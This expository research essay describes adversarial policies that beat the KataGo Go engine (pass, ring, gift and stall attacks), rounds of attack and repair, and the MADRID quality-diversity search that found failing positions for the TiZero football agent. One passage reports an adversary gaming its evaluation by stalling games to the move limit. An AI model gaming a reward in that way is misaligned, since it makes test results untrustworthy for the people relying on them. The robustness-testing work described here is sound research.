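KataGo's pass was a mistake under the scoring rules it had trained under and was configured to use. Some people objected that a human would also pass here and expect the opponent to agree that the scattered stones are dead, but Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. The mistake was shallow, though, and the adversary's win rate dropped to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. A-MCTS-R raised it to 88%, but at 16 visits even that version won only 8%.

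### The cyclic attack

To block the pass attack, Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside territory that the opponent could no longer take. This rule barely changed KataGo's strength. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. They then used the longer curriculum to train an adversary against the patched KataGo, and it learned what they call the cyclic attack.

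| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Unpatched | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The adversary begins the attack with a small group of stones in one quarter of the board that looks dead to a normal player. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside. Elsewhere, the adversary plays close to the edges, which leaves KataGo dominant in the centre and may explain why KataGo so often ignores moves there. Finally, the adversary fills the ring's last liberties (the empty points next to a group, without which it is captured) and captures the whole ring at once. The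 attack needs space and does not work on boards smaller than 12 by 12.

An expert Go player on the team analyzed a game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. The adversary began the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones and won by a huge margin with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. After that the ring was lost, although the game went on for another 109 moves. In most games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture.

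The ring itself seems to cause KataGo's misjudgment. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differ by a stone or two, which breaks the ring without changing who is winning or the best next move, and many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when that information returns to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe.

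More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. This figure is less exact than the others because it comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Running that much search in parallel also weakens KataGo somewhat. Still, an ordinary weak player would win none of these games.

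The adversary also learned to set traps further in advance. In games that an earlier version won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. For the final version against 10 million visits, the average was 8.4, so a search has to look further ahead to detect the danger. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to save each game. It picked a losing move all five times.

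The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about a hundred times as many as the pass adversary. Much of that training improved it only slightly. A version saved after 1,206 GPU-days, 7.6% of the compute used to train KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Other engines and human players

The adversary won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which ran at settings strong enough to beat KataGo with 128 visits more than half the time. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so the other engines kept making moves it did not expect. An experienced Go player, commenting on the blog post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, suggested that the win rates were also low because the adversary had memorised particular move sequences for setting up the ring.

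Its adversaries are specialised even to particular KataGo networks. As the pass adversary trained against the strongest network, its win rate against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to around 22%.

Human players got much better results from the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself without computer help. He is a strong amateur, which the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares to an international master in chess. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his results. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On the online Go server KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available there. He lost the other game even though he captured the ring,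 because the bot had enough points elsewhere. He also won a game in which the bot started with nine extra stones. A top human player would almost never lose with that advantage.

Other players have since used the attack against more engines, and *Vision transformer*, another page on the same website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. All five, like KataGo, use convolutional networks, which process the board through many small overlapping windows. A later engine with a different design was also vulnerable. The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo therefore understate how widespread the weakness is, because the adversary learned a version of the attack that fits KataGo, whereas a person who understands the idea can adapt it to a new engine.

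Timbers and colleagues concurrently used a similar method to train an adversary that won 90% of its Go games against a private copy of AlphaZero when the copy played without search, and 65% when it used 800 visits. This kind of training can therefore succeed against agents other than KataGo.

### Why one run ends with one exploit

Training maximises V(A, T), the adversary's average result against the target. An adversary that used one trick in a fraction q of its games and another trick in the rest would get

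q · V₁ + (1 − q) · V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the average results of the two tricks. This is never more than the better trick earns alone, so knowing two tricks earns nothing extra. An adversary that already won by passing could have gained at most a tenth of a percentage point by switching to rings. Its training data also come from its own games, and once nearly all of them end in an early pass, they contain hardly any rings to learn from. The exploit that a run ends with is then likely to be the one that was easiest to reach.

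According to *Pass attack*, on the project's website, the team wrote the rule against passing to keep its adversaries from getting stuck on that exploit. Raising KataGo's visits might also have forced the adversaries to change strategy, because the pass attack fails against even a little search. But an adversary that had specialised in passing would then lose nearly every game and have few wins to guide it towards another strategy.

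An adversary can pass through several exploits during training before settling on one. The Go expert on the team reviewed games from the cyclic adversary's training at intervals of about a tenth of the run. At first it beat weak, early KataGo networks with no strategy he could identify. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties amid many single stones that KataGo could capture. This beat the strongest network when KataGo played without search, but won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps the adversary was mostly capturing rings of stones, and it started to win consistently against deep search near 500 million. The final adversary rarely used the earlier trick, which is known only because the team saved intermediate versions and reviewed their games.

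An adversary's initial weights can affect which exploit it learns. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched KataGo, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. It learned to set up a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there. Both players should then pass, but the patch forbids KataGo to do so. This adversary lost to the unpatched KataGo, so the patch had created the vulnerability it exploited.

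Repeating the training with new random seeds might therefore find different exploits, but nothing in the objective prevents five runs from finding the same one. Keeping only the best of five runs, as Gleave and colleagues did, would also discard an adversary that won in a new way but less often.

Blocking a known exploit by hand pushes training towards a new one, provided that someone understands the exploit and can write a rule against it. Such a rule was easy to write for the passing exploit, because passing is a single move. There is no comparably simple rule for recognising when a ring is in danger, so KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training games instead. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes new adversaries that beat the retrained networks, mostly by capturing rings of a different shape.

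## Repairing an agent and attacking it again

Wang and colleagues found a second exploit in KataGo by blocking the first one and attacking again. Tseng, McLean and their co-authors repeated the process on a larger scale in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, testing three ways of defending a Go program and training fifteen new adversaries against the defended networks. All three defences failed, and fourteen of the fifteen adversaries relied on rings.

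### Self-play from ring positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began repairing it in December 2022. Rings rarely arise in ordinary self-play, so the network had little training in evaluating them. Wu wrote out positions by hand, based on the ring adversary's games, and had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from them. KataGo plays both sides to the end, and the result corrects the network's estimate of who was winning. Online Go players found other kinds of ring position, which were also added to the training, and the share of games started from ring positions rose to a few tenths of a percent.

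The repair worked against the adversary that had prompted it. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, KataGo's May 2023 network beat the original ring adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the repaired network. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games when the network searched with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when it searched with 100,000. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

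By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much training on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary again, against successive KataGo networks released over several months, and called the result the continuous adversary. It beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The original adversary had varied the shape of the small group inside the ring, but the continuous adversary built nearly the same shape every time. The researchers suspect that the repair left fewer weaknesses, so only a narrow attack worked reliably.

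They also trained an adversary against the December network from a much earlier starting point, and it found a different attack. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo adds a second stone to a single stone that is already in danger, for no benefit, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone. KataGo cannot immediately recapture that stone, because doing so would restore the exact position from before the gift, and the positional superko rule forbids repeating a position. The adversary uses the extra move to complete a second eye (an enclosed empty point) for a group that was otherwise dead. A group with two eyes is safe from capture, so KataGo loses a large area to the adversary. In one game on the page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It let the adversary revive one dead group in this way at move 344 and another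 at move 366, and lost. The mistake is odd because the network's input marks the moves that superko forbids.

The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. Its training also exposed a flaw in the test. The program scored the unfinished board when a game reached the move limit, so the adversary eventually dragged out 59% of its games to the limit with long fights over repeated captures. The researchers began counting such games as losses, and later as worse than any ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped.

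In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for a further 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the new KataGo network. The resulting "big" adversary builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It also beat the December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary. The December network was therefore already vulnerable to large rings when the researchers were finding smaller ones.

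### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Writing positions by hand requires someone who understands the exploit. Tseng and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require this. They started with the original ring adversary and the 2022 KataGo network, which had never trained on ring positions. In each round they retrained KataGo until its win rate against the current adversary stopped improving, then froze it and retrained the adversary. In KataGo's training, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its ordinary strength.

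The repairs mostly worked. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each new adversary, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. It became slightly weaker at normal Go, and the unrepaired 2022 network beat the final version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about eighteen times as much.

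All nine adversaries captured rings, but in different ways. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth to sixth staked out territory and let KataGo move into it, so that KataGo itself cut off the inside group. The seventh and eighth used inside groups containing kos, shapes in which the players can take turns recapturing a single stone. The ninth used a small diamond of four stones. It won 59% of games against the final KataGo network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. By then, the whole line of adversaries had used 26% as much compute as the target.

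In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did badly once KataGo used even modest search. The networks from those rounds were still vulnerable, since the ninth adversary beat the networks from all the earlier rounds, even at high visit counts. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining a poor attack. They had trained only against targets using up to 16 or 32 visits, because deeper search took too much compute. The experiment is therefore a limited test of the method, since KataGo was practising against weak attacks in several rounds. More compute for the adversaries might have produced a more robust network.

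An outside attacker would not have the intermediate networks, so the researchers trained two more adversaries directly against the final one. One is called the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It gets KataGo to build a ring partly out of bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner can play on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

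The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The stall adversary won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. It begins each game by passing several times, and the researchers do not know why this helps. When KataGo plays White, it could pass in reply and win on the points that White receives for moving second, but a default setting prevents this.

### A network without convolutions

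All the strong Go programs known to be vulnerable to the ring attack used convolutional networks. Wu had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive that fails for larger groups. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and every patch can exchange information with every other patch in each layer. If convolutional networks are vulnerable because each layer combines information only within small windows of the board, a transformer should do better.

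Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professional players. The original ring adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuned adversary also beat a convolutional network trained as a control, so its attack was not specific to transformers.

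A position on an 11 by 11 board shows the problem more directly. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone, which broke the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%.

The experiment makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. It is less informative about transformers in general, because this one took much less compute to train than KataGo and had not trained on any ring positions. The researchers acknowledge that a deeper network might do better, although the 11 by 11 position is evidence against the idea that 16 layers cannot take in a whole ring. They also cite another group's hybrid of the two designs, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network but still got some wrong. Of the remaining explanations, they most suspect self-play. Both the transformer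 and the control network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they trained and got stronger.

### How the starting checkpoint steers the search

Each of these adversaries started from a checkpoint, a saved version of an earlier adversary. The table lists the main adversaries and the compute used to train each one, relative to the total compute used to train the target. These figures include the compute used to train the earlier adversaries.

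| Adversary | Target | Starting checkpoint | Win rate (target's visits) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | Early, before rings | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | Ring adversary, May 2023 | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | Ring adversary, May 2023 | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Ninth-round | KataGo after nine repairs | Eighth-round adversary | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
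| Atari | KataGo after nine repairs | Early, before rings | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Stall | KataGo after nine repairs | Original ring adversary | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Transformer | Vision transformer | Original ring adversary | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer itself took little compute to train.

The early checkpoint comes from the original adversary's training run, when the adversary first beat KataGo playing without search and had not yet learned to capture rings. Tseng and colleagues chose it to encourage exploration. Training from it produced the gift attack against the December 2023 network, but only another ring attack, the atari attack, against the network that had been repaired nine times. The thirteen other adversaries all started from a version that already captured rings, and all thirteen kept doing so, since such an adversary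 needs only a small change to win again.

Two runs from the early checkpoint, with different targets, are too few to estimate how often that start would lead to a new kind of attack. The starting point also does not explain which attacks hold up against deep search. The gift and atari adversaries, which started early, both fail against it, but so does the stall adversary, which started from a finished ring adversary. The big adversary also started late and had a similarly coarse sequence of opponents, yet it succeeds. Tseng and colleagues think the outcome of training depends heavily on its path and partly on chance. In another run, they started an adversary from the weights of the 2022 KataGo network, and it made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps.

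### Counting the exploits

KataGo loses to the attacks from both projects in three main ways: by passing too early, losing a ring, or giving away two stones. This leaves out the seki attack, which worked only against the patched KataGo. Wu groups the attacks in much the same way. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's blog post about the defences, he points out that the atari and transformer attacks are still ring attacks, and he doubts that the particular variant one adversary settles on means much. He expects each adversary to find one or two flaws more or less arbitrarily and miss many others.

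A human player can answer nearly all the ring attacks in the same way, by capturing the small group inside before the ring itself runs out of liberties. KataGo, however, could learn to defend against a ring of one shape and still lose to a ring of another. The adversaries are also specialised. The continuous adversary won only 5% of games against the network with nine repairs, although the ninth-round adversary won 36% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it.

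The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the adversary had probably learned to set up the gift against one particular opponent.

Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, tried the attacks by hand. He beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with a big ring. Copying the continuous adversary took more than twenty attempts, at 512 visits. His gift attack worked against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. It works only if KataGo rates the gift as worth playing and doesn't search that part of the board long enough to find the loss, which follows within a few moves. With a ring, the fatal mistake can come long before the capture, so extra search helps much less. A little search also defeats the pass attack. The gift and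 pass attacks, the two exceptions to the ring pattern, therefore exploit shallow mistakes, and a tester who looked only for exploits that survive deep search would have missed them.

Repeated attack and repair is a poor way to collect different weaknesses, at least in the form that Tseng and colleagues used. Repairing an agent against one ring shape leaves other ring shapes as the nearest way to win, and starting each adversary from the previous one keeps the search in that area. Nine rounds and more than 5,000 GPU-days yielded nine variations on one idea. A new kind of exploit came from restarting from an earlier point. The exploits in such a sequence are also found against different networks, so they may not all be weaknesses of any one agent. Listing one agent's weaknesses requires playing all the adversaries against it or checking how it evaluates their positions.

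The method works better as a test of repairs. Every repaired network easily beat the old adversary but was still vulnerable to a newly trained one, so testing against only the old adversary would have wrongly suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

### KataGo since 2024

According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions, training to fix blind spots and misjudged positions continued after the May 2024 network and through 2025. In 2026 KataGo released a new transformer-based design, which the Go analysis service AI Sensei adopted. AI Sensei's notice *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but does not mention rings.

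No published adversary appears to have been trained against a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so nobody has shown whether the later networks resist new ring attacks. Their better play in ordinary fights is weak evidence that they do, because the earlier networks were already very strong when adversaries beat them. The test on the smaller transformer is a reason for doubt, but the new networks differ from it in size and training. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups as something Go programs struggle with.

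## MADRID: an archive of failures across game states and opponents

Go adversaries are rewarded only for winning, so researchers got different exploits mainly by blocking old ones or restarting training from an earlier checkpoint. Quality-diversity search instead looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the tester chooses. MADRID uses it in football to search for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly.

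### The best overall and the best in every cell

Ordinary optimisation starts with a measure of quality, f, and looks for the single solution x with the highest f(x). Quality-diversity search adds a descriptor, b(x), which is a short list of measured features. For each possible value s of the descriptor, it looks for

the x with the highest f(x) among all x for which b(x) = s

As Tjanaka, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *pyribs*, storing a solution for every value of a continuous feature would take infinite memory. Many methods therefore divide the range of features into a grid of cells, called an archive, and store the best solution found for each cell.

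Suppose a tester knows of three football levels where TiZero has a regret of 1.5 with the ball near the opponent's penalty spot, 0.9 with the ball in midfield and 0.6 with the ball near its own goal. A search for the highest regret would return only the first level, while an archive sorted by the ball's position would keep all three.

MADRID builds on MAP-Elites, a method that Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is a search for chess programs, in which quality is the percentage of games won and the descriptor records how aggressively and how quickly a program plays. Ordinary optimisation would return the strongest program, whereas MAP-Elites would return the strongest program for each combination of aggression and speed, such as quick and aggressive or slow and cautious.

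### MAP-Elites step by step

The algorithm begins with an empty archive and works as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions, measure the quality and descriptor of each, and put them in the matching cells. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its solution.
3. Change the copy slightly at random, which is called mutation.
4. Measure the quality and descriptor of the mutated copy.
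5. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell is occupied, replace the occupant only if the copy has higher quality.
6. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

The mutated copy may land in a different cell from its parent, and it competes only with the occupant of the cell where it lands. A mediocre solution can therefore survive indefinitely if the search finds no better one with similar features. Mouret and Clune repeat a comparison by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed an earlier method of this kind and likened judging very different solutions by a single measure to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed.

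Keeping these weaker solutions can also help the search find better ones, because the route to a very good solution may pass through mediocre ones with different features, which an ordinary search would discard. Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". Their archive sorted the networks by modularity and total connection cost. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and also found a better network, even though the ordinary algorithm's only aim was to find the best one. They also traced the ancestry of four networks in the archive, and the lineages often crossed several regions of the grid. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary, though the comparison used 20 independent runs of each method.

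An archive is diverse only in the features its descriptor includes. If TiZero has two unrelated faults that show up with the ball in the same area, the levels that expose them fall in the same cell, and the search keeps only the one with higher regret.

### Levels, ball positions and reference policies

A MADRID level consists of 42 numbers, the two coordinates of each of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The goalkeepers always start near their own goals. MADRID draws every coordinate of the initial random levels independently, so attackers and defenders start in no particular formation. Offside applies as usual, and play continues when the ball changes sides or goes out.

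Samvelyan and colleagues use the position of the ball as the descriptor because it distinguishes attacking situations from defensive ones. They divide the pitch into 160 equal areas. The archive's third axis is the reference policy that the search used to estimate regret. The 51 reference policies are the 48 saved versions of TiZero and the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots, so the archive has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

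Unlike in many uses of MAP-Elites, the descriptor in football is part of the solution itself. A tester can put the ball anywhere, whereas a robot designer usually cannot tell from a blueprint which cell the robot will fall into. Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a program can step through the features directly, because it could try every cell. Doing so would easily fill MADRID's archive, but it would not reveal how to arrange the 20 players so that TiZero fails.

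A tester could instead run 160 separate searches, each with the ball confined to one area. The argument for a shared archive is that a formation that makes TiZero play badly when the ball is in one area will often do so when the ball is slightly further along the pitch. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites produced better solutions in each cell than separate searches did, but that experiment was not about football. Sharing plausibly helps here too, but Samvelyan and colleagues did not test this, since they compared MADRID only with random sampling of levels.

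In the published algorithm, a mutated level keeps its parent's reference policy, so the archive is in effect 51 separate grids of 160 cells. If a level exposes a fault with the 30th saved version of TiZero as the reference policy, the search never tests that level with the 31st. Testing one level with all 51 policies would take 4 + 51 × 4 = 208 matches instead of 408, because the search could reuse TiZero's four matches against its own copy, which don't involve the reference policy.

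### One iteration with invented numbers

Suppose the search picks a cell just outside the opponent's penalty area, with the 40th saved version of TiZero as the reference policy. The level stored there has a regret of 0.75, and the ball is at x = 0.62, y = 0.05.

The mutation adds a separate random number to each of the 42 coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The simulator's x-coordinate runs from −1 at one goal line to 1 at the other, so 0.1 is about five metres along the pitch. Suppose the ball moves to x = 0.70, y = −0.01, a defender who was blocking the way to goal moves aside, and the other players shift by similar distances.

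The cells are also about 0.1 wide, so a mutation usually moves the ball into a different cell. If the ball starts at a random point in a roughly square cell, only about one mutated level in eight stays in its parent's cell. In this example, the ball lands in a neighbouring cell, closer to the goal.

MADRID then runs eight matches from the new positions, four of each kind, to estimate regret. Each lasts at most 128 steps, or about 13 seconds of football.

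| Match | Reference policy against TiZero | TiZero against its copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The estimated regret is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If the new cell already holds a level with a regret of 0.75, the new level replaces it. If the cell holds one with a regret of 1.25, the search discards the new level, even though that level is better than its parent. The parent stays in its own cell in both cases.

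With four matches of each kind, regrets come in steps of 0.25, so ties are common, and in a tie the existing level stays. If the new cell is empty, the search would store the level even with a regret of −0.5, meaning that TiZero did better than the reference policy. A filled cell is therefore evidence of a weakness only if the stored regret is clearly positive.

The last line of the published pseudocode mistakenly stores the new level's descriptor, which is the ball's position, instead of the level itself. An archive of ball positions alone would leave the next iteration with no player coordinates to mutate. The paper's copy of the MAP-Elites pseudocode has the same mistake, but Mouret and Clune's original stores the solution. Samvelyan's thesis repeats MADRID's pseudocode without correcting it.

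### What CMA-ME changes

In plain MAP-Elites, the mutation size is fixed. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a variant called CMA-ME, which Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*. It generates new levels with several emitters, each running its own search. An emitter has a central level and a covariance matrix, which determines how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. It draws a batch of levels around its centre, and the algorithm tests them all. Levels that filled an empty cell rank first, in order of regret, followed by levels that beat an existing occupant, in order of improvement. The emitter then moves its centre and reshapes its matrix towards the best-ranked levels. For example, if shifting a striker left and a defender right together keeps producing improvements, later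 batches will make that combined shift more often. If no level in a batch enters the archive, the emitter restarts from a random level in the archive.

Fontaine and colleagues compared the variant with plain MAP-Elites in a search for neural networks that play the card game Hearthstone. They also tested CMA-ES, the optimiser on which CMA-ME is based, which looks only for the best solution. The descriptor recorded how many cards a network held on average and how long its games lasted. Each method tried 50,000 networks per run, and each network played 200 games.

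| Method | Win rate of the best network | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 43.4% | 16.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.2% |
| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.9% |

The best network CMA-ES found was weaker than the best from either of the other two methods. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that it got stuck on aggressive strategies, which win a few games early in the search but may not lead to better ones. These results favour CMA-ME, but the measurements behind them were much more reliable than MADRID's. Ranking by improvement works well when the improvements are real, but with MADRID's four matches of each kind, a large improvement can be luck, which would pull an emitter towards the wrong levels.

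Samvelyan and colleagues used four emitters, initial noise of 0.1 and 5,000 steps. They also set an offset of −2 for the QD score, a common metric that sums the quality of every filled cell. Regret can be as low as −2, so without the offset, filling a cell with a poor level could lower the total. With the offset, each filled cell contributes between 0 and 4.

### How much it costs

MADRID tests several levels in each of its 5,000 steps. It uses the library pyribs, which, as Tjanaka and colleagues describe, normally collects a batch of solutions from every emitter at each step. Samvelyan and colleagues do not give the batch size, but four emitters must produce at least four levels a step. That means at least 32 short matches a step, or 160,000 in total. The total would be much higher with larger batches. Fontaine and colleagues used 37 solutions per emitter in some experiments, which would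 mean 148 levels a step for MADRID.

Larger batches also make lucky estimates more likely to end up in the archive. The earlier calculation assumed one level per step, which gave each area about 31 tries. With four levels per step, each area gets about 125 tries. In the level where both policies score half the time, this raises the chance that at least one try looks like a serious weakness from about 67% to about 99%.

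A run of 5,000 steps took about 8.5 days on one V100 GPU and ten CPUs, or 147 seconds a step. Samvelyan and colleagues repeated the search with three random seeds, but they don't make clear whether one run covers a single reference policy or all 51. The total compute differs by a factor of 51 between the two readings.

| | One run per reference policy | One run for all 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per run | 160 | 8,160 |
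| Runs for three seeds | 153 | 3 |
| Total GPU-days | about 1,300 | about 25 |

The paper assigns three seeds to each of the 51 policies, which suggests 153 runs. But the pseudocode draws a level and its reference policy together from one large archive, which suggests that each run covers all 51 policies. If so, and if each step tested only four levels, the average cell would get fewer than three tries per run, which is very few for a search that works by gradual improvement. The thesis has the same wording as the paper. Under either reading, the random-sampling baselines needed additional runs.

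Samvelyan and colleagues call MADRID fast and contrast it with attacks that rely on compute-heavy tree search. The low total fits this description, since it is close to the 20 GPU-days needed for the passing adversary in Go, but the high total does not, since it is more than half of the 2,223 GPU-days used for the ring adversary. These comparisons are rough because a football match and a Go game need very different amounts of computation.

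MADRID probably spends most of its time playing matches. Tjanaka and colleagues say that evaluating solutions usually takes far longer than running the search algorithm, and Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. The matches are independent, so a tester with more processors could run them in parallel and finish sooner, though the total computation would not fall. Tjanaka and colleagues also describe variants that, unlike MADRID, train a model to predict the results and use real evaluations only for the promising candidates.

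### What MADRID needs and what it does without

MADRID needs a simulator that can start a match from any arrangement of players. The football simulator can do this, but a tester who can only play an agent on an online server could not use the method in its current form. MADRID also needs levels that can change by small amounts. In football, a mutation can add 0.1 to a player's position. Go stones can only sit on whole points, so a version for board games would need another kind of mutation. It would also need a different library, because pyribs handles only continuous numbers.

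MADRID needs no gradients and uses only match results from the target, so it works with any agent architecture, as Samvelyan and colleagues point out. It also trains no adversary, so it avoids the problem Wang and colleagues had to solve in Go, where an untrained adversary would never have won a game to learn from. MADRID's reference policies can already play football, and one of them only has to do better than TiZero for about 13 seconds.

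TiZero's developers had already done the computation needed to train the reference policies. Samvelyan and colleagues thank Shiyu Huang, one of those developers, for access to the 48 saved versions. Without such access, a tester would have only the three built-in bots, and the archive would shrink to 480 cells.

The choice of reference policies also limits which weaknesses the search can find. If TiZero plays badly in some situation and none of the 51 policies does better, the estimated regret is zero or negative, and the level looks harmless. This is a realistic danger because 48 of the policies are earlier versions of TiZero and may share its weaknesses. In Go, KataGo's developer found that older versions of its network misjudged the gift positions too, so a search using them as reference policies could easily have missed that weakness. The three bots follow hand-written rules, so they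 are less likely to share faults TiZero acquired in training.

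## What MADRID found in the TiZero football agent

Samvelyan and colleagues applied MADRID to TiZero because it was the leading agent for the full eleven-a-side game in Google Research Football. How TiZero was trained and how well it plays in ordinary matches both matter for judging the failures they found.

### How TiZero learned to play

In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) set out to train an agent from scratch. Most earlier work had used small practice scenarios, such as shooting at an empty goal. The previous best agent for the full game, TiKick, had learned from recordings of matches played by WeKick, the winner of a 2020 competition with more than 1,000 entries.

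TiZero's ten outfield players share one neural network. Each player's input is 268 numbers describing the player, the ball, both teams and the match, along with a player number that lets the same network act as a defender or a striker. The network has a memory of earlier play. Lin and colleagues trained it with a variant of proximal policy optimisation. The usual version for teams limits how much one update can change the probability of each player's action. They instead multiplied the ten players' ratios of new to old probability and limited the product. If every player becomes 3% more likely to repeat an action, the team's combined action becomes 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34 times as likely. They thought treating the team's action as a unit might improve coordination.

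An untrained agent almost never scores in a full match, so training began with the players and the ball close to the opponent's goal, against slow opponents with little stamina. Lin and colleagues designed ten difficulty levels by hand, with later levels starting farther from goal and against stronger opponents. At each level, the opponent was a copy of TiZero from the level before. Besides rewarding goals, they added small rewards, including 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal and 0.0001 for each time step in possession.

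After the tenth step, training alternated between two phases. In the first, TiZero played 80% of its matches against its most recent saved version and the rest against older ones, until it won 80% of its matches against the most recent. In the second, it played against the whole pool of saved versions, facing each with probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p is TiZero's chance of beating that version. For example, it faced a version it beat in 50% of matches 25 times as often as one it beat in 90%. Once its average win rate over the pool passed 80%, it joined the pool and the cycle began again.

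Lin and colleagues intended this scheme to deal with non-transitivity, where an agent that learns to beat its newest opponent may lose to an older one. But they measured how varied the pool becomes in noughts and crosses, not football.

TiZero was trained for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two A100 GPUs. The table shows how it and three other agents performed in Lin and colleagues' evaluation.

| Agent | Wins | Losses | Average goal difference | Passes per match | Skill rating |
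|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | 6.5% | +2.27 | 19.2 | 45.2 |
| TiKick | 54.3% | 23.5% | +0.71 | 7.0 | 37.2 |
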